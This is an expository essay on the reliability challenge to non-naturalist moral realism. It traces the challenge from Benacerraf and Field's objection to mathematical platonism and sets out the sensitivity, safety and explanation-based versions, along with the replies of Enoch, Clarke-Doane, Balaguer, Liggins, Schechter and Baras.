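# What the reliability challenge to moral realism demands: correlation, sensitivity, safety, modal security or explanation

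## The challenge and the terms it is stated in

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. The reliability challenge is an objection to non-naturalist realism, whose defenders hold that moral facts cause nothing. Critics ask how, in that case, people's moral beliefs could have come to be mostly true.

If someone believes that killing for fun is wrong, the non-naturalist agrees that this is a fact. But that fact has never affected anyone. It did not lead her parents to teach her what they taught her, and it did nothing to her eyes or her brain. By contrast, she believes that the kettle is boiling because she hears it whistle, so the kettle is part of the explanation of how she got that belief right. The explanation of her moral belief includes her upbringing, her feelings and perhaps the history of her species, but it does not seem to include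 the wrongness of killing.

The realist must explain the correlation between people's moral beliefs and the moral facts. Realists think that people are right about a great many moral questions, so that for most moral propositions, those who believe them are right. One true belief could be luck, but this correlation looks too extensive to be explained that way.

*The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* (Lutz) traces the challenge to the philosophy of mathematics. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about numbers, which cause nothing, if knowledge requires a causal connection to the thing known. Hartry Field later dropped the assumption about causes and asked for an explanation of reliability instead, which is why many philosophers speak of the Benacerraf–Field challenge. *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (Clarke-Doane 2015) distinguishes this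 request from a request to defend one's moral beliefs. A realist might have a decent argument for every moral belief she holds and still have no idea why beliefs reached in that way match facts that have no causal effect on her.

### What the non-naturalist believes

On Clarke-Doane's account, a moral realist reads moral sentences literally and takes some of them to be true independently of anyone's believing them, where the independence is causal, counterfactual and constitutive. The value of a banknote lacks this independence, since the note is worth ten dollars because people treat it as worth ten dollars, and it would lose that value if they all stopped. The realist holds that slavery, by contrast, would still have been wrong if everyone had come to think it acceptable, and that nobody's opinion is part of what its wrongness consists in.

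The "non-naturalist" part is harder to define. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* is the standard example of the view, and David Enoch, Derek Parfit and Russ Shafer-Landau are among its recent defenders, but philosophers disagree about what makes a property natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight proposals, from being a subject for the natural sciences to conferring causal powers. Lutz's definition, that a natural fact is one that can explain our observations, fits this debate best. The non-naturalist moral realism that the reliability challenge targets therefore holds that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, that they are not natural facts, and that they are causally inert, meaning that they have no effects.

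A non-naturalist who calls moral properties inert denies that an act's wrongness causes anything, but she can still say that the act is wrong because it is cruel.

### Possible worlds, near and far

Much of the debate concerns what would have been true if things had been different, which philosophers discuss in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is the one we live in. A truth is necessary if it holds in every possible world and contingent if it holds in ours but fails in some other. It is contingent that London hosted the 2012 Olympics, since the committee could have chosen another city. On the usual view, it is necessary that gold atoms have 79 protons, because a substance made of other atoms would not be gold even if it looked like it. Chemists and physicists had to discover this, since nobody could have worked it out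 from the meaning of the word "gold". This kind of necessity is called metaphysical necessity, and it differs from the conceptual necessity that all bachelors are unmarried.

Philosophers call a possible world nearer the more similar it is to ours. Robert Nozick, who did much to bring these ideas into the theory of knowledge, held that you know there is a tree in your garden partly because you would not believe it if there were none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes the nearest world without the tree as one in which nobody planted it. There you look out and see grass, so you don't believe there is a tree. There are also worlds in which you are a brain in a vat with a vivid impression of a tree, but they are too unlike ours to count. Something could easily have happened if it happens in some near world. Nobody has an exact measure of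 nearness, and some of the disputes over moral beliefs depend on which worlds one counts.

Moral facts have a constraint of their own, called supervenience, which is that there can be no moral difference without a non-moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles his clients' money. It seems there could not be a second embezzlement exactly like this one, with the same sum, method, trusting customers and consequences, that was right. If the second act is right, something else about it must differ. Philosophers dispute whether to describe that other difference in terms of natural facts, non-moral facts or whatever descriptive words pick out, and supervenience does not explain why the pattern holds. But almost everyone on both sides of the reliability debate accepts some version of supervenience.

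Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) argue in *Modal Security* that, given supervenience, some moral truths are necessary. Any act with all the non-moral features of the manager's act is wrong in every possible world. Such necessary truths link non-moral features to moral ones, as moral principles are usually taken to do. The verdict on this particular manager is contingent, however, since he could have left the money alone.

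### Knowledge, justification and how to lose them

A belief is justified when the believer has good enough grounds for it, but knowledge requires more. Kelp's *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* uses a familiar example in which you look at your watch and it reads 8:22. It is 8:22, but the watch stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you had good reason to trust the watch, but you don't know the time, because you were right by luck.

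Now suppose someone tells you the watch has stopped. It may still be 8:22, but you are no longer justified in believing that because of the watch. This is undermining evidence (Kelp and others say "undercutting"), which takes away a belief's justification without being evidence that the belief is false. Kelp's example is a surface that looks red to you, until you hear that a red lamp is shining on it. The surface might still be red. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think a belief is false. For example, you have tickets for a concert tonight and have checked the date three times, but then you get a message that a band member is ill and the show is off.

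The watch example also shows how a point about knowledge can become a point about justification. Lutz's principle is that if knowledge requires a feature that a belief can lack without the believer noticing, then a believer who learns that her belief lacks it is no longer justified in holding it. This is why so much of the debate about what people are justified in believing is about what separates knowledge from a belief that is true by luck. Sensitivity and safety are the two best-known attempts to define the difference.

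### Sensitivity

According to Clarke-Doane and Baras, a belief that p is sensitive if and only if, had p been false, the believer would not still have believed p had she used the method she actually used to determine whether p. A method is a way of forming a belief, such as looking, asking someone, or working it out on paper.

Nozick himself saw that the sensitivity test needs a clause about method. His example, which Zhao (2025) discusses at length in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, is a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry, and she would still have believed it. Without the clause about method, her belief therefore fails the test, which is absurd, because she is looking straight at him. With the method held fixed, the question is what she would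 have believed if he had been ill and she had looked at him. She would have seen that he was ill, so her belief passes.

The position of the clause matters too. Zhao changes the story so that the grandmother's eyes are too poor to tell a sick child from a healthy one. Some philosophers ask whether, in the nearest world where the boy is ill, she believes by looking that he is well. In that world she does not look, because the family has kept him away and reassured her, so her actual belief passes the test even though it is plainly true only by luck. Clarke-Doane and Baras's wording has us suppose both that he is ill and that she looks. She would then wrongly believe that he is well, so her actual belief fails the test, as it should.

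That version faces a problem in another case that Zhao discusses. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment block and believes, moments later, that it is in the basement. The chute has never failed, so surely he knows where the bag is. Yet in the nearest world where he drops the bag and it does not reach the basement, it snags on the way down and he still believes it is in the basement, so his belief is insensitive. Cases like this have led many philosophers to think that sensitivity is too strong a condition, at least on knowledge, and to turn to safety.

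### Safety

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Ernie's belief is safe because a snag in that chute is a remote possibility. The grandmother's belief is also safe, even if her grandson could easily have been ill this week, because she would then have formed her false belief from what her family told her, not from seeing him.

This rough definition of safety has to be extended to cover similar questions. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone who works out tips by a bad rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. Suppose she rounds the bill to the nearest ten dollars and takes a fifth. For $9.98 this gives $2.00, which is correct to the cent. She could not easily have gone wrong about that sum, since the answer is always $2.00 and her rule always gives it. But the rule also gives $2.00 for a bill of $14.00, when the answer is $2.80, so nobody would call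 her belief about the first bill safe. On the full definition, a belief that p is safe if and only if the believer could not easily have had a false belief as to whether q, for any proposition q similar enough to p, by the method she actually used to determine whether p.

The repair matters most for necessary truths. In *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, Pritchard (2013) describes someone who decides a sum by flipping a coin and so comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. That belief is true in every possible world, but his method is hopeless because the coin could easily have led him to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. If moral principles are necessary, any true belief in a moral principle would pass a test that checked only whether the principle could have been false.

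Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no helpful answer to the question of how similar is similar enough. A matching difficulty, known as the generality problem, arises over how to describe the method used to form a belief. The grandmother's method could be described as looking at her grandson in good light, looking at people, or forming opinions about her family. If the method is described narrowly enough, nearly every true belief counts as safe, and if it is described broadly enough, almost none does. They reply that any serious theory of knowledge will face some version of this problem. That is fair, but it means that a verdict of "safe" is never more precise than the description of the method behind it. Safety theorists also differ over how much error they allow. Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any near world, whereas Pritchard allows none in the nearest worlds but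 a little in worlds further out.

A belief can be unsafe because the truth could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same. A belief based on the stopped watch is unsafe in this way, since a minute later the watch would still have read 8:22 when the time was 8:23. A belief can also be unsafe because you could easily have believed something else while the truth stayed the same. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a pill that unpredictably makes you believe either a claim or its denial. If you took it and came to believe the truth, you could just as easily have come to believe the falsehood. If moral principles are necessary, they could not have been different, so the worry has to be that our beliefs about them could easily have been.

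### What an answer might have to show

The best-known recent source of worry is the evolutionary debunking argument, which Sharon Street, Richard Joyce and others have defended. Its premise is that natural selection explains why people have their moral beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that anyone who learns this loses her justification for those beliefs, at least if moral facts are what the realist says they are.

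Nobody on either side takes this for rebutting evidence. That evolution disposed us to think slavery wrong is no reason to think slavery permissible. If the argument works, it works by undermining, and then its defenders owe an account of what exactly the evolutionary story shows to be amiss with the belief. What they say about that fixes what a realist would have to do in reply. Philosophers have proposed five different things:

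1. Explain why our moral beliefs and the moral facts match as often as they do.
2. Show that our moral beliefs are sensitive, so that if the moral facts had been different, we would not still have believed what we do.
3. Show that our moral beliefs are safe, so that we could not easily have had false ones.
4. Show that nothing we have learned gives us reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are sensitive or safe, which is all that the principle called modal security asks.
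5. Show that there is an explanatory link between the moral facts and our believing them.

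## Field's platonist: the demand to explain a match between beliefs and facts

The demand to explain why beliefs match facts began as an objection to mathematical platonism. Platonists hold that numbers, sets and other mathematical objects exist independently of human minds and languages, and that they are abstract, meaning they have no location in space and cause nothing. On this view, 17 was prime before anyone could count, and its being prime has never affected a mathematician. The platonist therefore faces a difficulty about numbers much like the one the non-naturalist faces about right and wrong.

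### Benacerraf's causal argument

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, Benacerraf set two requirements for any account of mathematical truth. First, it should treat sentences about numbers like other sentences, so that if "there are two pubs on this street" is true because two pubs exist there, "there are two primes between 10 and 15" is true because two such numbers exist. Second, it should fit a reasonable theory of how people know things. Benacerraf argued that platonists meet the first requirement but not the second.

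Benacerraf relied on a causal theory of knowledge, on which a person knows that a sentence is true only if they have some causal relation to the things its words refer to. In his example, Hermione knows that she is holding a black truffle because she sees it, and seeing it involves the truffle affecting her. But the number 17 does not affect anyone. If the platonist is right about numbers and the causal theorist is right about knowledge, nobody knows that 17 is prime. Benacerraf did not accept that conclusion, and he hoped that someone would find an account that met both requirements.

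Few philosophers now accept the causal theory. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, points out that Alvin Goldman, whose 1967 paper Benacerraf cited, had confined the theory to empirical knowledge. The theory also fails for some ordinary knowledge. You know that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise cannot have caused you to believe it. David Lewis thought that our knowledge of mathematics refutes the theory, and many philosophers are surer that we have such knowledge than they are of any general claim about what knowledge requires. Still, W. D. Hart called it "a crime against the intellect" to use the faults of the causal theory to hide the problem Benacerraf had noticed.

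### Field's version and the village in Nepal

Field's *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989) restates the problem without mentioning knowledge. Panza (2017), in *On Benacerraf's Dilemma, Again*, gives Field's wording: for most mathematical sentences substituted for "p", if mathematicians accept "p", then p. A platonist who thinks mathematicians are good at their subject has to accept this, and Field asks her to explain it.

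The platonist can easily explain part of this match. Mathematicians accept most theorems because they have proved them from axioms, which leaves her to explain why the axioms they accept are true. Field can also see why those axioms are consistent, since mathematicians who run into a contradiction revise the axioms that led to it. But axioms can be consistent without being true, just as a detective novel can be free of contradictions although none of it happened.

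Field compares the platonist to someone who claims that nearly all his beliefs about daily happenings in a remote village in Nepal are true, although no mechanism connects his beliefs with the village. Suppose he tells you every morning who has quarrelled there, but has never visited or spoken to anyone who has. You don't need a theory of knowledge to doubt him. You would stop doubting him if you learned that a cousin in the village phoned him every night. The platonist can't offer a similar explanation, because on his own account numbers have no effect on anyone.

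The comparison is imperfect, because the villagers could have quarrelled about something else, whereas most philosophers think that 17 is necessarily prime. Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference.

### What Field grants and what he claims

Field lets the platonist assume that mathematical objects exist and that the standard theories describe them correctly, so her beliefs are true. He also allows that she may have good reasons for those beliefs, such as their initial plausibility or science's apparent need for mathematics (a kind of support that Gilbert Harman thought ethics lacks). But he claims that if it appears impossible in principle to explain how her beliefs reflect the facts so well, this tends to "undermine the belief in mathematical entities", whatever reasons she had for it.

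The words "in principle" are essential. People were justified in trusting their eyes for thousands of years before anyone knew how vision worked, and the explanation is still incomplete. A platonist who merely has no explanation yet is in the same position. Field thinks she should worry if she has reason to believe there could never be one, and she does, because her own theory rules out any connection between numbers and people.

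Baras (2017), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, explains that for Field, mathematical intuition gives the platonist an initial justification, which later considerations can defeat. She can therefore lose her justification by thinking about philosophy, just as a person who trusts his watch loses his when someone tells him it has stopped.

### Why this is not general scepticism

Field lets people use everything they already believe when they explain why their beliefs are mostly right. They can explain why their eyes are mostly right by describing how light from a table reaches the retina, how the brain processes the signal, and why animals that saw badly left fewer descendants. Scientists learned all of this partly by looking at things, so it would not satisfy a sceptic who wants proof, without relying on the senses, that we are not brains in vats. Nobody can give that proof,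 so if Field were asking for something similar, platonists could reply that beliefs about numbers are no worse off than beliefs about tables. But the account of eyesight does answer Field's question, and the platonist has no comparable account of her mathematical beliefs, even though she can assume all of mathematics.

Topey (2020), in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility*, treats Field's principle as a requirement of coherence. On this reading, nobody can justifiably keep both her beliefs about a subject and a theory on which it is impossible in principle to explain why those beliefs are accurate.

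John Burgess and Gideon Rosen suspected that Field's argument was the sceptical argument in another form. They pointed out that nobody has shown that mathematicians arrived at their axioms by a reliable process, but philosophers have not agreed on what justifies ordinary perceptual judgements either, and it would be silly to stop trusting our eyes until they do. Liggins (2006), in *Is there a good epistemological argument against platonism?*, replies that Field asks only how our beliefs come to be reliable, not what justifies them. If a philosopher held that physical objects have no effect on our experiences of them, the accuracy of sight would be a mystery, and the sensible response would be to reject the theory and go on trusting our eyes. Liggins thinks that Field's argument against platonism works in the same way.

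So a non-naturalist cannot dismiss the moral version of the challenge as the general question of how anybody knows anything, because it allows her to assume that slavery is wrong and that most of her other moral beliefs are true. David Enoch, himself a non-naturalist, regards this version as the most troubling epistemological challenge to his view.

### Three different things to explain

Field describes the missing explanation in more than one way. In 2005 he traced the problem to the idea that our mathematical beliefs would have been the same even if the mathematical facts had been different. This suggests that the platonist must show counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the facts had been different, her beliefs would have been different to match. Clarke-Doane objects that even perception fails this test if we take it literally, because in some worlds where the physical facts are very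 different, we are deluded and do not notice. He thinks the reasonable version is sensitivity, which considers only the nearest worlds where a particular belief is false. But if mathematical truths are necessary, beliefs in them pass that test trivially on the standard account of counterfactuals.

Elsewhere Field asks for a unified explanation. Baras illustrates this with an example based on one of Field's. John and Judy say they are not a couple, but over the past year people have seen them close together at the cinema and in cafés, clubs and museums. Explaining where John was at each hour, and separately where Judy was, would account for every sighting but not for why they were so often in the same place. If they are a couple, that explains all the sightings at once.

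Field also offers a version of the challenge that doesn't depend on how things might have been. If a critic says that it makes no sense to imagine different mathematical facts, Field replies that the platonist must still explain the actual correlation between our believing "p" and its being the case that p.

A belief can meet one of these demands without meeting another. The man who relied on a coin to tell him that 2 + 2 = 4 trivially passes the sensitivity test, but the explanation of his belief (the coin landed heads) has nothing to do with the explanation of the fact. It is less clear what would count as explaining the actual correlation. A non-naturalist could say that natural selection explains why people believe it is wrong to kill their children, and that the harm done to the children explains why it is wrong. This meets the request if two separate explanations are enough, but not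 if the explanation has to be unified, because, like the two lists for John and Judy, it explains each side without explaining why they match.

Burgess and Rosen argued that there is little correlation to explain, because a platonist about sets has just two facts to account for: the full hierarchy of sets exists, and people believe that it does. Two facts make a much less striking correlation than thousands do. This is a good reply if a single claim sums up the axioms. A utilitarian, who thinks that every moral truth follows from one principle about well-being, might give a similar reply about morality. It helps a realist less if she thinks that cruelty, broken promises and unfairness are wrong for separate reasons, since she then has many principles to be right about.

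Field's critics also question whether the explanation has to be causal. Øystein Linnebo points out that a first-order theory (one in a standard kind of logical language) is consistent just when some structure makes all its sentences true, and logicians explain this correlation with a proof. In *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, also from 2017, Baras develops a reply for the realist along these lines, on which a missing causal or constitutive link does not rule out other types of explanation. The example from logic shows that two things can be correlated for non-causal reasons, but both things in it are mathematical, while the platonist has to connect mathematics with people's beliefs.

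### Full-blooded platonism

Field accepts that one kind of platonist can answer his challenge. In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Balaguer (1995) defends full-blooded platonism, the view that every mathematical object that logically could exist does exist. It follows that every consistent mathematical theory is true of some of them. For instance, the standard axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Ordinary platonists think there is one universe of sets, so a theory that includes the hypothesis and a theory that includes its denial cannot both be right. On Balaguer's view both theories are true, but of different sets.

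He applies the idea to Field's Nepalese village, which he admits he could not know about without some access to it. But if every possible Nepalese village existed, he could sit at home and dream one up, and his beliefs would be true of the village that matched them. Although not all possible villages exist, full-blooded platonists hold that all possible mathematical objects do.

His explanation of why mathematicians are reliable has three steps:

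1. Mathematicians are fairly good at telling consistent theories from inconsistent ones, and they can do this without any contact with mathematical objects.
2. They use this skill when they decide which theories to accept, so the theories they accept are mostly consistent.
3. If full-blooded platonism is true, consistent theories truly describe some part of mathematics, so the theories mathematicians accept are mostly true.

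One might object that hardly any mathematician has heard of full-blooded platonism, so it is still a matter of luck that their theories are true. Balaguer replies that this sets too high a standard. When we explain why sight is reliable, we assume that there is a physical world of the sort that gives rise to accurate perceptions, without requiring everyone who sees a table to have established this first. Since Field accepts that explanation of sight, he has to accept the same kind of explanation for mathematics. Field agreed that views like Balaguer's seem to give an intelligible explanation of mathematical knowledge.

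Moral realists could not easily adopt this answer. If every consistent moral code were true of its own kind of wrongness, a doctor deciding whether to help a patient die would learn that it is wrong in one sense and permissible in another, and she would still have to decide what to do. Slaveholders with a consistent code would have been right about their own kind of wrongness, but realists hold that they were mistaken.

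### Is the demand really for safety?

Clarke-Doane uses Field's concession to work out what Field must be asking for. Full-blooded platonism guarantees that if we had accepted different but consistent axioms, they would have been true as well. It does not make our beliefs counterfactually dependent on the mathematical facts, since Balaguer himself says the physical world would be exactly as it is if there had never been any mathematical objects, and our brains and beliefs would then be the same too.

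Clarke-Doane doubts that anyone needs that much. If we had perceptual beliefs about goblins, they would be false, but this doesn't worry us, because we could not easily have had them. The falsity of alternative beliefs matters only if we could easily have held them. He concludes that the reasonable demand is for safety. As with moral principles, the danger is that our beliefs, rather than the truths, could easily have been different. Full-blooded platonism rules out this kind of error because it implies that the alternative beliefs would also have been true.

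An ordinary platonist may be able to rule it out too, by showing that we could not easily have had other beliefs. Perhaps evolution made our core mathematical beliefs inevitable, and the rest of mathematics is the best way to systematise them. Clarke-Doane admits this is speculative, since evolution more obviously favours beliefs about how many predators are nearby than beliefs about pure numbers. But Field's challenge needs the explanation to look impossible in principle, which it does not.

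Clarke-Doane treats the complaint about coincidence in a similar way. If 2 + 3 = 5 is a necessary truth, its probability is 1. Suppose our history gave us a 99% chance of believing it. The chance that it is true and that we believe it is then also 99%, so the match was never improbable. Similarly, if John and Judy both had jobs that kept them in the museum all day, nobody would need a romance to explain why they were there together. One could still ask how the belief that our history made almost inevitable came to be the true one. Clarke-Doane replies that once we have shown that our beliefs are safe and sensitive, it is hard to see why failing to answer this question should make us give them up.

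Clarke-Doane's inference from full-blooded platonism is less secure, because the view supplies more than safety. On Balaguer's account, a theory's consistency helps explain why mathematicians accept it and also guarantees that it is true. That looks like a unified explanation of the actual correlation. An ordinary platonist who says that evolution made our beliefs inevitable has no such explanation, since what made us believe the axioms has no bearing on what makes them true. Clarke-Doane writes that he cannot think of any relevant sense, other than safety, in which full-blooded platonists explain our reliability, but Field could have accepted their answer because it is unified.

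### Liggins's reply

Liggins (2018), in *The Reality of Field's Epistemological Challenge to Platonism*, argues that Clarke-Doane has misunderstood Field. Sjölin Wirling (2019), in *What is Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism?*, separates two readings, which differ over which belief is at risk. Clarke-Doane and many others take Field to mean that if platonism is true and nobody can explain our reliability, we are not justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Liggins takes the target to be platonism itself, because a theory is worse if it makes a striking fact impossible to explain, in this case the fact that mathematicians are so often right.

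This matters for Clarke-Doane's argument, because he asks how a missing explanation could take away our justification for our mathematical beliefs if they are safe and sensitive. On Liggins's reading, Field never said that it would. A platonist could convince everyone that we were bound to form true beliefs about arithmetic, but on her theory it would still be a brute fact that the beliefs we were bound to form are true.

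Field's writing gives some support to each reading. In 1989 he wrote that the belief in mathematical entities is undermined, as Liggins says. But in 2005 he wrote that if our mathematical beliefs can be right only by coincidence, this undermines those beliefs, as Clarke-Doane says.

Liggins's reading also has a gap, which Sjölin Wirling describes. The best-known reason to believe in numbers is that science cannot do without them. If our unexplained reliability is evidence that numbers don't exist, it has to be strong enough to outweigh that reason, and it is not obvious why an object should have to help explain how we came to be right about it. If our unexplained reliability instead undermines the argument from science, we need to know why indispensability to science is normally good evidence that a thing exists but is not in this case. She finds no good answer to either question in the literature.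 *Neutrality and Force in Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism* (2024) generalises the complaint, arguing that no existing version of the objection both avoids controversial assumptions about knowledge and justification and has much force against platonists.

If Clarke-Doane is right about what Field meant, a moral realist could lose her justification for believing that killing for fun is wrong, and she can defend that justification by showing that the belief is safe and sensitive. If Liggins is right, there may be nothing wrong with her moral beliefs, but she has to defend non-naturalism, which she can do only by explaining the match or by showing that it needs no explanation.

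## Enoch's moral realist: what would explain the match

David Enoch is a non-naturalist who accepts that the match needs explaining and thinks he can explain it. He set out his version of the challenge in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) and again in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), and many writers on ethics have adopted that version. It concerns normative truths, which are truths about what people ought to do or have reason to do. Moral truths are one kind of normative truth, but there are others. For example, you have a reason to see a dentist when your tooth hurts, though this is hardly a moral truth.

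### The readings Enoch rejects

People often put the challenge as a question about how anyone could have access to facts that have no effects. Enoch thinks this question is too vague to answer. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises him, nobody has explained what access is apart from justification, reliability and knowledge, so he considers those instead.

Enoch doesn't think that justification is a special problem for realists. Philosophers disagree about what justifies beliefs of any kind, including beliefs about tables. The realist's rivals in ethics have the problem too, since constructivists, who think that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, must also say what justifies someone in believing that an act is wrong. Enoch adds that we judge theories of justification partly by whether they fit our firmest convictions, so a theory on which nobody is justified in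 believing that killing for fun is wrong would do badly. This is a good reply to a critic who relies on a general theory of justification, but it is less useful against one who points to something we have learned, such as the evolutionary history of our moral beliefs.

Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, and Enoch thinks a realist can claim all three. People have moral beliefs, a critic can't just assume that they are false, and justification is no harder for the realist than for anyone else. Cases like the stopped watch show that knowledge requires something more, and if that is a causal link with the fact, the non-naturalist has a problem. But philosophers have never agreed on what the extra condition is, and Enoch would rather doubt a proposed condition than give up the moral beliefs it rules out.

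Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* (2023), worries less about knowledge. He thinks that even if non-naturalists had to admit that nobody has moral knowledge, they could keep their justified true beliefs, and that would be good enough. But they couldn't keep their justification if Lutz is right that people lose it when they learn that a belief lacks something knowledge requires. Schechter offers a counterexample to Lutz's claim. Suppose you learn that anyone in your room who has a justified true belief about the weather is right only by luck. He thinks this gives you no reason to suspect that your belief is false, so you may keep it. That seems doubtful, since someone who learned the same about her belief about the time would look for another clock.

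Enoch also sets aside general scepticism, because the possibility that we are brains in vats threatens all our beliefs, not just normative ones. He wants a challenge that is specific to normative beliefs and harder for realists to meet than for their rivals. It must not assume that realism is false, and it should avoid disputed notions like knowledge and justification.

### A correlation that may be "too much to believe"

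Enoch still uses the notion of reliability, but he counts a class of beliefs as reliable simply if a large enough portion of it is true. Realists believe that our normative judgements mostly match the normative truths, and Enoch asks what explains this correlation. The realist thinks that the truths neither depend on our judgements nor cause them. This leaves her with a striking correlation and no explanation for it, which Enoch writes "may just be too much to believe".

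Reliability in this sense is only a high success rate, which can come from luck. Lutz describes a sharpshooter who hits the target with all six shots, each time by a fluke, and another who has real skill but misses because of freak gusts of wind. Enoch's definition counts the lucky one as reliable, and the challenge is to explain the success rate. Lutz objects that knowledge doesn't require a high success rate. Someone who believes dozens of false conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination can still know that Kennedy was shot. He concludes that Enoch's demand is not really about knowledge or justification, and that it resembles the demand that non-naturalists explain supervenience. In both cases, critics point to a pattern and complain that the theory cannot account for it.

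Enoch thinks that failure to explain the match would hurt the realist in two ways. If the correlation is too much to believe, that is a reason to reject non-naturalism. And a realist who became convinced that nobody could explain the reliability of her normative beliefs should conclude that they are unreliable, which would remove her justification for them. Enoch doubts that metaethics has knock-down arguments and compares theories by their total of "plausibility points", so he thinks neither problem would settle the matter alone. Schechter likewise treats an unexplained match as a drawback that other considerations might outweigh. But a realist who had lost her justification for her moral beliefs would have little reason to care about her theory's total.

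How much this counts against realism depends on how good the match is. Schechter points out that the match is more striking the more often we are right, and the larger and more varied the group that "we" refers to. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Enoch does not find the match particularly impressive, which makes it easier to explain. A realist who goes so far as to say that people do barely better than chance has almost nothing to explain, but she also has no reason to trust her own moral beliefs.

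Enoch's own explanation starts from the premise that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favoured creatures whose judgements helped them to survive and reproduce, such as the judgement that they should care for their children. If survival is somewhat good, then things that promote it are generally somewhat good too, so many of the judgements that selection favoured are true. Selection pushed our judgements towards survival, which happens to be good, but the goodness of survival didn't cause the selection or the judgements. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, Leibniz's term for the way mind and body correspond without affecting each other. He is explaining only a rough match, so he doesn't need survival to be worth any sacrifice or to be the only good thing. Other philosophers have built similar explanations around facts other than the goodness of survival.

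One might object that Enoch assumes a normative truth, that survival is good, to explain why we believe normative truths. Selection would surely have made us think survival good whether it was or not. Schechter thinks the assumption is legitimate, since this challenge, like Field's, lets the realist use her own views to answer it. But the realist can't dismiss the challenge by arguing that our moral beliefs are reliable and that such a striking fact must have an explanation. She has to give the explanation, or at least sketch it. Schechter isn't satisfied with the explanations of this type that philosophers have given so far.

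### How the mechanism works and how we came to have it

Suppose you find a pocket calculator that always gives the right answer. You could ask how it works, and an engineer could explain how its circuits add and multiply. You could also ask how it came to have those circuits, and the answer would be that people who knew arithmetic designed it. Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, separates two similar questions about our beliefs. The operational question is how our way of forming beliefs works so as to produce true ones. The etiological question is how we came to have a way of forming beliefs that does so. The account of eyesight that satisfies Field answers both, since optics and the brain explain how sight produces true beliefs, and natural selection explains how we came to have sight that does this.

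Schechter thinks that a non-naturalist can answer the operational question about morality fairly easily. Perhaps people have a mental mechanism that relies, without their noticing, on general principles, such as that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong. When they consider a case, the mechanism combines these principles with their beliefs about the case and produces a verdict. If the principles are roughly correct, the verdicts will mostly be correct too. Schechter claims only that a realist can accept an explanation like this, not that moral judgement actually works this way.

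The etiological question is harder. On this account, evolution and upbringing gave us a mechanism with roughly correct principles when they might have built in others, and we need to explain why. The calculator's designers knew arithmetic, but on the non-naturalist's view the moral truths had no influence on whatever shaped us. Schechter thinks the reliability challenge should focus on this question.

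Clarke-Doane has two replies, both about mathematics. First, the etiological question may not make sense. To find out whether our ancestors acquired a mechanism because it was reliable, or because of some other feature that happens to make it reliable, we would have to ask which mechanism would have helped them if the truths had been different. That may not be a sensible question if 2 + 3 could not have been anything but 5. Second, he repeats that even if the etiological question makes sense, failing to answer it is no reason to give up beliefs we can show to be safe and sensitive.

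The first reply works against someone who asks whether selection favoured our moral mechanism because it was reliable. But Enoch never says that selection favoured it for that reason. He says that selection favoured survival, and that because survival is good, judgements that serve it are often true. He can say this without considering what would have happened if survival had been bad. Clarke-Doane might answer that Enoch has explained only how we came to have our moral mechanism, and then added a premise from which it follows that the mechanism is fairly reliable. That is a fair description, but it is not obvious that anything more is needed.

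### Explaining the beliefs is enough

Baras argues that a realist needs even less than Enoch provides. He first asks what kind of explanation a striking correlation calls for. Suppose someone flips two apparently fair coins a hundred times each, and the two sequences match perfectly. We wouldn't be satisfied to hear that this was a coincidence, or to get a list of the exact speed and angle of all two hundred flips. The list would imply the result, but it would still be remarkable that those speeds and angles came together. Nor would it be enough to learn that both coins were weighted to land heads about 59% of the time, since that makes a perfect match about twenty times more probable but still extremely improbable. Baras concludes that we want an explanation on which the match was highly probable. He also considers Roger White's similar proposal that we want a stable explanation, meaning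 one on which the match couldn't easily have failed to happen.

Now suppose we learn that the first coin has two heads. Its hundred heads are no longer surprising, so we only have to explain why the second coin landed heads every time. If the second coin turns out to be very heavily weighted towards heads, we have explained the match, even though the two explanations are unrelated. Baras thinks basic moral truths are like the two-headed coin. If they are necessary, they could not have been otherwise. Once scientists explain why we were very likely to have our basic moral beliefs, the realist can explain why those beliefs match the truths by adding that those beliefs are necessarily true.

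On this view Enoch doesn't need his premise about survival, because any explanation that makes our moral beliefs highly probable will do. Enoch and others told Baras they thought it essential that the process that shaped us had a good aim. Baras replied that anyone who trusts her moral beliefs can say this about whatever process produced them. If nature was "aiming" to give her those beliefs, it had the good aim of giving her true ones.

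Critics find the explanation too thin for this reason. If a species had evolved to approve of cruelty towards strangers, its philosophers could explain why they approve of it, add that such cruelty is necessarily good, and say that their approval matches the moral truth. Schechter calls this sort of explanation trivial. He grants that he has no general theory of explanation to prove the point, but he thinks that explaining why we hold certain beliefs, and then remarking that they are true, does not explain why we hold true ones. Harjit Bhogal has also argued against minimal explanations of this kind.

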